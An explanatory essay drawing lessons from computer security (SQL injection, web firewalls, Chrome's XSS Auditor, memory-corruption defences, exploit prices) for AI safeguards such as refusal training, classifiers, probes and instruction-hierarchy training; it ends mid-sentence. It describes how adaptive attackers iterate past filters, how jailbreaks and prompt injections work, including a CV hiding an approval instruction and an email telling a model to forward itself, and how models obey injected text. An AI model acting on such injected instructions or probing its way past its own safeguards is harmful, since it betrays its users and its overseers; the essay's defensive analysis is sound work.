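# Lessons from computer security for AI safeguards: layered defence, attacker costs and why filters fail against attackers who adapt

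## What filters do, and what an adaptive attacker changes

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The best-known safeguards surround language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many are filters, which inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block whatever they classify as harmful. Filters are much older than language models. Mail providers have run spam filters since the 1990s, antivirus programs scan files for known malware, and website firewalls inspect incoming requests.

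Computer security filters worked well against attacks their designers had already seen, but less well against people who noticed the block, changed something and tried again. The field has decades of experience with how filters fail, how much effort attackers need to get past them and which defences lasted longer. Developers of language models now face a version of the same problem. Some of the lessons apply directly, but others apply poorly because a language model takes instructions in ordinary language and nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a request.

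### How developers protect a deployed model

Refusal training puts the safeguard in the model itself. A developer further trains a model that already writes fluent text on dangerous requests paired with safe replies, until it declines such requests without any outside check. The training usually includes attempted jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. This training can raise refusal rates a lot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks on high-risk biology, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The gap somewhat overstates the improvement, because attack programs had written those prompts to beat earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly on them.

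Input and output filters are separate from the model and are usually smaller language models trained as classifiers. Each one scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. An input filter checks the user's request before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer as the model produces it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and can cut it off halfway. Some answers look harmless until they are read with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tested an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and answer together, on the company's Claude models (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). It needed about 50% more computation than the separate filters it replaced.

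A probe avoids most of that expense by reusing work the model has already done. For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer of the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and squashes the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A single token can produce an unusual score, so their system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens before acting on them.

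Developers tend to run a check that needs little compute on everything and a more demanding one on whatever looks suspicious. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and a nearly equal mix of the two scores decided the outcome. Anthropic uses the same pattern for cybersecurity requests to a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), flagged requests on most interfaces go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, which OpenAI has trained to reason about its safety rules, then decides which answers to block.

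These checks each cover a single exchange or conversation, while account enforcement covers what an account does over weeks. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI reviews it automatically and sometimes manually. It can then monitor the account more closely, switch it to stricter refusals, withdraw the riskiest capabilities or ban it. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool because a researcher studying an attack and a criminal planning one may send very similar requests. It also runs separate programmes that give vetted researchers wider access.

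In this arrangement, which security engineers call defence in depth, an attacker has to get through every one of several layers. A layer adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the others. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

### Who attacks whom

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, though people often use one name for both. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document, which the model reads while working for the user and which make it act against the user's wishes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They add that jailbreaks mostly aim at publicly harmful content, while injections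 aim to hurt particular people, for instance by stealing their data, deleting their files or sending email in their name. Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and usage is still inconsistent. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override a developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection and the hidden kind "indirect".

A jailbreaker needs an account, which the company can watch and ban. Someone who plants an injection on a web page needs no account, and banning the account that misbehaved would punish the victim. A request for help with a dangerous pathogen is also suspicious in any wording the filter can decode, but an injected instruction may ask for something the user does every day, like forwarding a file, and be an attack only because of where it came from.

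### What the attacker knows

A static test measures a safeguard against a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand, which is a reasonable way to check whether old attacks still work. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to beat it. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the attacker proposes variants, tries them, keeps the ones that came closest and starts again from those. A person can run the loop by hand, or a program can run it thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks against 12 published defences and got through most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero for the attacker.

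Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even then, and Claude Shannon later put the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". They assume this because many people share a system's design, it leaks sooner or later, and replacing it can take years. A key, by contrast, is short, and its owner can change it in minutes.

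Filters fit this principle awkwardly because a trained classifier has no key. Its closest equivalent is the exact boundary between what it passes and what it blocks. Every answer reveals a little of that boundary to the person asking, whereas a wrong guess at a good cipher's key reveals almost nothing about the right one. Developers do keep some details private, and OpenAI omits from its public card whatever it thinks would help attackers, but it doesn't rely on that secrecy when it tests. In much of its internal red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses), testers can see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside users can't. With this access, testers found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI then added mitigations against them.

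Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Full access.** The attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states and can calculate which small change to the input would help most. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, is in this position, and can also strip out the safeguards altogether.
- **Scores.** The attacker can only send inputs, but gets numbers back. If a filter's harm score drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the attacker knows that the last change helped, even though the filter blocked both versions.
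- **Answers only.** The attacker sees the final output and nothing else. From a filter that means pass or block, so each try yields at most one bit of information about it.

Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot see only its answers, which slows their search for a way past the filters but doesn't end it. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times, learns each time whether the safeguards blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the session to try another route. This is fairly realistic for a patient outsider, except that not every product lets users go back.

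### Three small calculations

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful, and suppose its filter catches all 10. Suppose also that it has a false positive rate of 0.05%, meaning that it blocks 0.05% of the harmless exchanges by mistake. That is about the share of real traffic that the system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged, rightly or wrongly. The filter then blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day along with the 10 harmful ones, and the share of its blocks that are correct is

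10 / 5,010 ≈ 0.2%.

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter, with a tiny error rate on harmless requests, blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. For half of the blocks to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in a million. A company that banned every account on its first block would ban some 500 innocent customers for each one who had made a harmful request. Biologists and security staff would be wrongly blocked more often than most, because their work resembles what the filter is meant to detect. The rarity of harmful requests also limits how strict a filter can be. If a lower threshold made false positives ten times as common, the filter would block 50,000 harmless exchanges a day, and on these assumptions there would be no more harmful ones to catch.

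Repetition works in the attacker's favour. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 tries give

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and 3,000 tries give about 95%. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts is strong against someone who gets one attempt and weak against someone with a script. Testers run into the same problem from the other side: a tester who gives up after 400 tries would miss this attack about two times in three.

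OpenAI reports a measurement of this effect. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try were independent and equally likely to work, the success rates per try would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. Real tries don't fit those assumptions, because attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and never in others, and an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's attacks also came from an existing collection, so 8.5% is probably too low for an attacker who adapts to Astra specifically.

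The last calculation is the attacker's own. An attack is worth trying when

p × V > C,

where p is the chance that a try succeeds, V the value of a success and C the cost of a try. Say that a success is worth $10,000 to a fraudster, that one try in 1,000 works and that a try costs $2. Each try brings in $10 on average, so the fraudster carries on. The defender can change that by cutting the chance to one in 10,000, by cutting the value of a success to $1,000, or by pushing the cost of a try above $10. None of these makes the attack impossible.

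There is some evidence that safeguards both increase the effort a jailbreak takes and reduce the value of the help an attacker gets. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies compares two models released six months apart. The institute's team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours for the second. The team has still jailbroken every model it has tested, and the effort varies a lot by type of misuse. On one model, biological misuse took around five hours and other harmful categories about 10 minutes. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions under two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other, while guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who gets past the filter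 this way therefore receives worse help. However, the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

Nasr and colleagues would not accept an increase in the effort an attack takes as proof of robustness. They give the attacker a lot of computing power, and argue that a defence can't really be called secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. That seems right for an attacker who would put almost unlimited effort into succeeding, but too strict for a spammer. Measuring a defence by the hours it takes to break can also mislead, because only the first attacker may need that long. The 10-minute jailbreak in Davies's comparison was quick because the team used a public attack it already knew. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, one method that works for most harmful questions in a domain, because whoever finds it can pass it on.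 Anthropic accordingly rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others can obtain it.

One success is also worth much more to some attackers than to others. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of its biology safeguards, because it hypothesises that someone building a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A thief who wants one password from a mailbox needs only one prompt injection to work. So the same filter, with the same error rates, can be adequate in one setting and nearly useless in another, depending on what the attacker learns from each try, how much money or effort each try takes, and how many successes the attacker needs.

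## Injection attacks on websites, and why prompt injection lacks their cure

Most websites keep their data in a database and query it in SQL, a language of short written commands. A bank's site might build a command from a fixed part and whatever name the customer typed into a form:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'Smith'`

The apostrophes mark where the name starts and ends. When a customer called O'Brien fills in the form, the database treats the apostrophe in the name as the closing one, reads the name as O, and tries to interpret the remaining letters as part of the command. O'Brien gets an error message. An attacker would instead follow the apostrophe with valid SQL, such as a condition that is true of every customer, and might get back everyone's balance.

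This flaw is SQL injection. The security company Malwarebytes credits the researcher Jeff Forristal with first documenting it, in 1998. Attackers were still using it 25 years later. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers, followed a campaign that used it against a single file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations.

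### Cleaning the text, or separating it from the command

Searching the customer's text for dangerous characters is an obvious but unreliable defence. Banning the apostrophe would reject names like O'Brien, so developers usually "escape" it by adding a mark that makes the database treat it as an ordinary character. The rules differ between databases, and a developer has to apply them everywhere text enters a command. Some injections need no apostrophe, because SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard reference for web developers, marks escaping as "strongly discouraged" and offers no guarantee that it stops every injection. CISA and the FBI call this kind of cleaning brittle and hard to enforce at scale, and warn that attackers can often get around it.

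With a parameterised query, nobody has to recognise the attack. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`

The database fixes the meaning of the command at this point. The name arrives separately, as a value to compare with the stored names, and nothing in it can change what the command does. If somebody types a fragment of SQL into the form, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The method also works against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The popular database MySQL has supported it since 2004.

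A program can't use a placeholder for a table name, a column name or the sort order. In those cases, OWASP recommends matching the user's choice against a short list of permitted values, so that a user who clicks "newest first" selects SQL that the developer wrote. It also recommends least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. A login page only needs to read usernames and passwords, so its database account shouldn't be able to change them.

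### Firewalls that read a request differently from the website

Rewriting every query in an old program is slow, so many organisations put a filter in front of the program, either as well or instead. This filter, called a web application firewall, inspects each incoming request and blocks it if a field contains a forbidden pattern. Attackers first got past these firewalls by disguising the attack text, for instance with an encoding that the website undid but the firewall didn't. Firewall makers then added rules for the known disguises.

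Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, left the attack text alone and changed the formatting around it. A web request can have several parts, with markers showing where each starts and ends. If the firewall and the website interpret an unusual marker differently, the firewall may inspect a harmless part and miss the one the website acts on. The team checked that the firewalls blocked its plain attacks, then had a program generate 373,670 requests with altered formatting and send them through five widely used firewalls. It counted a bypass only when the software behind the firewall recovered the attack text intact. Firewalls tend to let through requests they can't parse, and without this check more than half of the altered requests would have counted as successes.

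After removing duplicates and changes that made no difference, Akhavani and colleagues had 1,207 distinct bypasses, each for a particular pairing of firewall and website software. (Their abstract lists all five firewalls as bypassed, but their results table shows Amazon's as an exception.) These bypasses show that a filter with a good rule for an attack can still miss it. The count isn't a bypass rate, and it gives little indication of how long a human attacker would need.

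The team fixed this with a program that checks each request against the published standard for web traffic and rewrites or rejects anything irregular. It stopped every bypass they had found because the firewall and the website now interpreted each request the same way, though it was no better at recognising attacks. A small classifier that guards a large language model has a similar problem when the large model can interpret disguised text that the classifier can't. English has no published standard that a developer could enforce in the same way.

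### Chrome's XSS Auditor

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a related mistake that takes effect in the browser. Suppose a site repeats a visitor's search term on the results page. If the term contains a script, the browser runs it as though it came from the site, so the script can read whatever the visitor can see there and do whatever the visitor can do. An attacker only has to get the victim to follow a link with the script in it.

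Google built a filter against cross-site scripting into its Chrome browser. According to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, the filter compared each request with the page that came back and looked for script that appeared in both. It could then disable the script or block the page. It did not try to catch scripts that an attacker had stored on the site earlier, or those that arise only from the page's own code.

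People kept finding ways past Chrome's XSS Auditor. Google fixed the bypasses as researchers reported them, according to Security Boulevard's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* (2019), but some could not be fixed inside the filter. If a site deleted all apostrophes from its input, perhaps as a crude defence against SQL injection, an attacker could scatter apostrophes through a script, and the site would in effect reassemble the attack by removing them. The Auditor compared the text from before the deletion with the page from after it, so it found no match. Braun, in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, reports that bypasses were so numerous that Chrome's security team did not treat them as security bugs.

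In July 2019 the Chrome engineer Thomas Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons for dropping the Auditor:

- "Bypasses abound."
- It stopped some legitimate sites from working.
- Once it had detected an attack, there was "nothing good to do".
- It leaked information from one site to another.
- Fixing all the leaks had proved difficult.

The leaks made the Auditor worse than a weak filter, because they gave attackers a new way to learn what a page contained. Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft engineer, explained in the discussion under Sepez's notice that an attacker could put a guess about the page's contents into a link, and if the Auditor reacted, the guess was right. Disabling only the offending script avoided blocking whole pages, but it let attackers turn off a page's own security code. Braun describes how an attacker could copy that code into the link so that the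 Auditor mistook it for an injection.

Sepez put no number on the bypasses. Google's Eduardo Vela Nava went further in a comment that Sophos quotes: "We haven't found any evidence the XSSAuditor stops any XSS". The Auditor may well still have stopped some careless attackers. Vela Nava also complained that the filter made it hard to explain to developers why they should still fix their bugs. Google disabled the Auditor on 5 August 2019 and removed it from Chrome 78. In *Intent to Remove*, Apple's Brent Fulgham (2021) announced the same removal for WebKit, the engine inside Safari, and called the benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

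The measures that replaced the Auditor limit what can run as code, rather than trying to recognise malicious scripts. Under a Content Security Policy, which Fulgham names as the modern defence, a site tells the browser in advance which scripts may run, and the browser refuses the rest. Vumetric's *Google Chrome is ditching its XSS detection tool* (2019) reports that Google was turning to Trusted Types, a feature that makes the browser refuse ordinary text wherever it could turn into code, unless the text has passed through a function that the site's developers approved. Unlike the Auditor, both measures require work from every site, and a careless policy can still let an attack through.

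### The NCSC's argument about prompt injection

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection because an application joins its developer's instructions to text from a stranger and gives a language model the result as one prompt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had earlier compared the two flaws itself. But in December 2025 David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it can lead developers to the wrong defences.

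One of David C's examples is a recruitment tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it. With a database, the developer could prevent this by sending the CV as a value. But a language model has no separate channel for values. It takes all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Developers can try to detect injections, mark outside text as data or train models to prioritise real instructions, but he regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

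He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead. The term comes from programmer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which ordinary users had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had used authority from the computer's operator to carry out a user's request. Hardy's solution was to have users supply a permission along with the file name. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file then has no permission to supply.

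An email assistant has its user's permission to read and send mail, but a stranger can email it a request that it may use that permission to carry out. In Hardy's case, the compiler's developers could have kept track of who supplied each file name. In a language model, every earlier token can influence the next one, so permissions don't stay attached to particular instructions. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

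His advice assumes that some risk will always remain. Developers and the managers responsible for the risk need to know that no product removes it. Designers should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use every tool it has, and should restrict those tools with ordinary program code. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing, while it is processing that text. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not send the user's files anywhere.

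Developers can also lower the odds of an injection by marking outside text as data, but David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may show up. Logging will miss some of these attempts, because someone planning to attack a user of a commercial assistant can often practise on their own account, which the victim's logs don't cover. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

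### Does the argument hold?

SQL injection is not as well solved as the comparison suggests. David C writes that it is now rare on websites. But MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, a ranking based on newly recorded vulnerabilities, puts cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Both claims could be true, since the ranking covers all kinds of software and doesn't measure what share of websites is vulnerable. Still, the cure has existed for more than 20 years, and many developers don't use it. If someone found an equivalent for language models, a lot of deployed software would probably lack it for years.

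A program that only predicts the next token can still learn to treat some tokens differently, and developers label each part of a prompt by its source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary chat data reinforces these labels, because the assistant in that data nearly always obeys the system's instructions. So models do learn a boundary of sorts. The database's boundary holds for any input because it comes from how the program works, whereas a learned boundary holds only for inputs similar enough to the training data, and nobody can say exactly how similar is enough. Attackers have already exploited this weakness by forging the labels, so that text from a web page appears to come from someone with more authority.

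### Training models to rank instructions by source

Instruction-hierarchy training is the main attempt to strengthen the habit. OpenAI published its first version in 2024. It trained GPT-3.5 to rank the system's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text returned by a tool, such as a web page or an email. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports that having models reason about which instruction has priority before they answer cut attack success rates by up to 20 percentage points.

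OpenAI's 2026 version has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Go down the levels in order of priority, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

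The model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the model not to reveal answers, so when a student asks for the answer, the model should help with the method instead.

Taken literally, the rule permits some prompt injections. If a user asks a model to summarise an email, and the email says "also forward it to this address", the two instructions don't conflict, because the model can do both. The model would therefore obey the email. OpenAI's own injection tests count that kind of behaviour as a failure, so the company clearly intends something stricter. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test suite from the AI security company HiddenLayer, states the stricter rule explicitly: text from a tool can inform the answer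 but has no authority to issue new instructions.

Guo and colleagues trained their model on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model, without safety training, wrote messages meant to break the rule. It tested each message on the current version of the model being trained and revised it based on the result. The tasks also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Leaving these requests out reduced the trained model's helpfulness score on a separate safety evaluation from 0.773 to 0.613.

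The team applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. On a static test of prompt injections, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. After the training, scores on science and maths questions held steady, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%.

Adaptive attackers still got through. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the same kinds of simple task. Each combination of system and task type had a bounty, usually $510, to be split among those who succeeded.

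| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks where the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second model checking the output | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Attackers therefore needed about 250 attempts per success instead of about 70, and about 500 with the output check. That is a real increase in effort, though most attempts took only a few minutes. The output check's contribution is less certain than it looks in the table. There were roughly 19 successes in 268 tasks with the check and 31 in 265 without it, and some of the difference could be luck. These attackers also targeted the model directly and could read its replies, whereas someone who plants an injection in an email often sees nothing unless it works.

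The team also trained a model to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini, whose parameters stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and kept rising as training went on, though the output check slowed the rise. In static tests, the same kind of check had seemed hardly worth adding to the improved model, so static tests can make a layer of defence look less useful than it is, as well as more useful.

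McCauley and colleagues compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. On average, the models followed the system's rules over a user's conflicting request 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over conflicting text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when the conflict was with a user and 61.2% when it was with text from a tool, so a developer can't assume that a model that obeys its system prompt will also resist injections. Models were better at refusing to disclose data (80.3%) than at ignoring an injected demand about the format of the answer (49.8%), though a reply in the wrong language does less harm than a leaked file.

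Adding a detailed warning about injections to the system prompt raised average resistance to injections in tool text from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the conflicts with tool text, in every category and with or without a warning. This is the best evidence that training can produce something close to a boundary, and it counts against strong versions of the next-token argument. But the injections came from fixed templates, and most asked for things that were harmless in themselves. GPT-5-Mini also scored 100% on a static test, but paid attackers then beat it on about one in nine of a different set of tasks. Some of Gray Swan's injections also worked on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model.

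*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the comparison with conventional security furthest. It ranks instructions on five levels and compares the rule that text from tools cannot override the platform's safety rules to "no write up", a rule from classic access control. An operating system enforces such a rule by refusing every forbidden write, whereas training only makes a model more likely to comply.

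Better training also doesn't settle which text should count as an instruction. On a website, a customer's name should never act as a command, so the developer can settle the question before the site goes live. But people ask assistants to follow the steps on a web page or the requests in a colleague's email, and then the model has to act on outside text. Willison, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, notes that OpenAI's 2024 paper advised against ignoring all instructions in untrusted text, since many are harmless and ignoring them makes the product worse. McCauley and colleagues would let a system delegate authority to a particular tool, such as a permission checker, but give none to a document that merely claims to have it. The model still has to use the text it receives to tell the two apart, and the attacker may have written some of that text.

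SQL has a small version of this problem because placeholders can't stand in for table names or sort orders. Developers solve it with a short list of permitted values. A similar list of permitted actions can protect an agent if its job is narrow enough for someone to write the list in advance.

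## Memory corruption: decades of patches, dearer exploits and safer languages

A database can keep a customer's name apart from the command that uses it. Inside an ordinary program this separation is harder, because computers store data and instructions in the same memory. C and C++, the languages behind most browsers and operating systems, also let a program write outside the space it set aside for a piece of data. This fragment of C copies a four-digit PIN that a user has typed:

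```
int pin[4];
int is_admin = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
    pin[i] = input[i];
```

The list `pin` has room for four digits. If the user types five, the loop writes the fifth into whatever comes next in memory. If that is `is_admin`, any digit except zero makes the user an administrator. Programmers call this a buffer overflow and can prevent it by stopping the loop after four digits, but C leaves that check to them, and in a program with millions of lines somebody eventually forgets it.

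Attackers usually want to do more than change one variable. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address near the function's own variables, which records where to continue afterwards. An overflow that overwrites the return address can send the program to instructions the attacker has chosen. A related mistake, use-after-free, happens when a program keeps using memory it has already given up, which may by then hold data the attacker supplied. Security engineers call flaws like these memory corruption. In the worst case, they let the attacker do everything the program has permission to do.

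### Defences that left the flaw in place

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), surveyed about 30 years of attempts to stop memory corruption attacks. They thought it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages. The makers of compilers, processors and operating systems had mostly left the flaws in place and tried to stop attackers from exploiting them.

A stack canary is a random number that the program places between a function's variables and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, and the program stops when it detects the change. Attackers turned to exploiting flaws that let them write to a chosen position and skip the canary, or to overwriting other stored addresses that no canary protects.

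Non-executable memory goes further by having the processor treat each block of memory as either writable or executable, so instructions that an attacker sends in as data won't run. Attackers responded by chaining together fragments of the program's own code. Large code libraries usually contain enough fragments to carry out any computation, and researchers have automated the search for these chains.

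With address randomisation, the operating system loads the parts of a program at unpredictable positions, so the attacker doesn't know where the useful fragments are. On older 32-bit machines, there were few enough possible positions for attackers to guess the right one. On newer machines, they mostly use a memory flaw to make the program reveal an address. Browsers are especially exposed because they run scripts from any website, and a script can read the leaked address and immediately use it to finish building the attack. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat both randomisation and non-executable memory, and five of them used scripts this way.

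Control-flow integrity checks each jump against a list of legitimate destinations, which the compiler works out in advance. The list has to be broad because many functions can return to many places, so an attacker can still choose among the permitted destinations. Control-flow integrity also doesn't stop the overflow in the PIN example, which changes a decision without sending the program anywhere unusual.

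Stronger defences existed, but almost nobody used them. The figures below come from the survey by Szekeres and colleagues, who took them from each tool's developers. The developers measured under different conditions, so the figures are rough.

| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | about 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
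| Address randomisation, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Complete memory-safety checks added to C | 116% | 300% | No |

Complete checking would have stopped every attack described above, but it more than doubled programs' running time. Szekeres and colleagues estimated that industry would accept a slowdown of at most about 10%. Defences also had to work with old software and avoid false alarms, because users won't accept a defence that crashes a working program. Developers of AI filters have a similar problem, which is why Anthropic does most of its checking with a probe that needs little compute.

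Szekeres and colleagues conclude that attackers could defeat all the deployed defences, and contestants broke into Chrome four times at hacking competitions in 2012. But an attacker who once needed only a single overflow and some code now often needed a way to take control, a way to leak an address and a chain of code fragments borrowed from the program itself. Google (2024) describes canaries and control-flow integrity, which came into use later, as mitigations that made exploits more expensive without reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

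### What brokers offer for a phone exploit

Brokers buy zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and sell them mainly to governments. Some brokers publish price lists, so some of this expense is visible.

In September 2016 the broker Zerodium tripled its offer for an exploit that fully takes over an up-to-date iPhone, from $500,000 to $1.5 million (Fortune, 2016). It raised the offer to $2 million in January 2019 for an attack that needed no click from the victim, according to Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*. A rival, Crowdfense, offered $3 million that year for an iPhone or Android exploit. In 2024 it offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android ones, an increase that 9to5Mac attributes partly to better security at Apple and Google.

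These lists are advertising. They show what a broker says it will pay, and high prices attract both sellers and journalists. Another broker, Operation Zero, offered $20 million for phone exploits. Its chief executive said that rivals probably paid more than their public lists showed, according to SecurityWeek, while an expert quoted in CPO Magazine called the $20 million "irrationally high". Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said in 2016 that iPhones were about 7.5 times harder to exploit than Android phones. He paid up to $1.5 million for iPhone exploits and up to $200,000 for Android ones, which is exactly the same ratio, so his estimate of difficulty may have come from the prices themselves.

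Prices have also fallen. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for an iPhone attack that needed one click from $1.5 million to $1 million because the market was "flooded" (9to5Mac, 2019). It now paid more for an Android takeover than for an iPhone one. Bekrar told Vice that the company had started refusing some iPhone exploits. Crowdfense's director agreed that more were on offer but said not all were good enough for intelligence agencies.

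Exploit prices depend on both how difficult an exploit is and how badly governments want it, and the two effects are hard to separate. The experts in Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* disagree about which matters more. Still, Zerodium's top iPhone price rose fourfold and Crowdfense's more than doubled, and both reports and engineering suggest that one flaw is now seldom enough to take over a phone. The defences probably did make exploits much more expensive, though price lists don't show how much of the increase they caused.

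High exploit prices don't protect everyone equally. A buyer who has paid millions for an exploit may save it for a few valuable targets, but can also reuse it until somebody notices. In 2019 it emerged that malicious websites had been attacking iPhone users for years. Other attackers avoid the expense by using methods that need no flaw in the phone's operating system, such as ordinary malware. A mobile security specialist told CPO Magazine that more attacks now use such methods.

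### Removing the flaw with a safer language

In a memory-safe language, the PIN program would stop with an error at the fifth digit. Java and Python have worked this way for decades, but they give programmers too little control over the hardware to write much of an operating system. Rust offers that control. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after giving it up, and the finished program checks as it runs that each list position it uses is inside the list. Programmers can take over some of these checks by marking a block of code "unsafe", which they sometimes have to do to communicate with hardware or older C code.

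Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. This worked better than one might expect, because flaws in old code gradually disappear as people find and fix them. If flaws last λ years on average and their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

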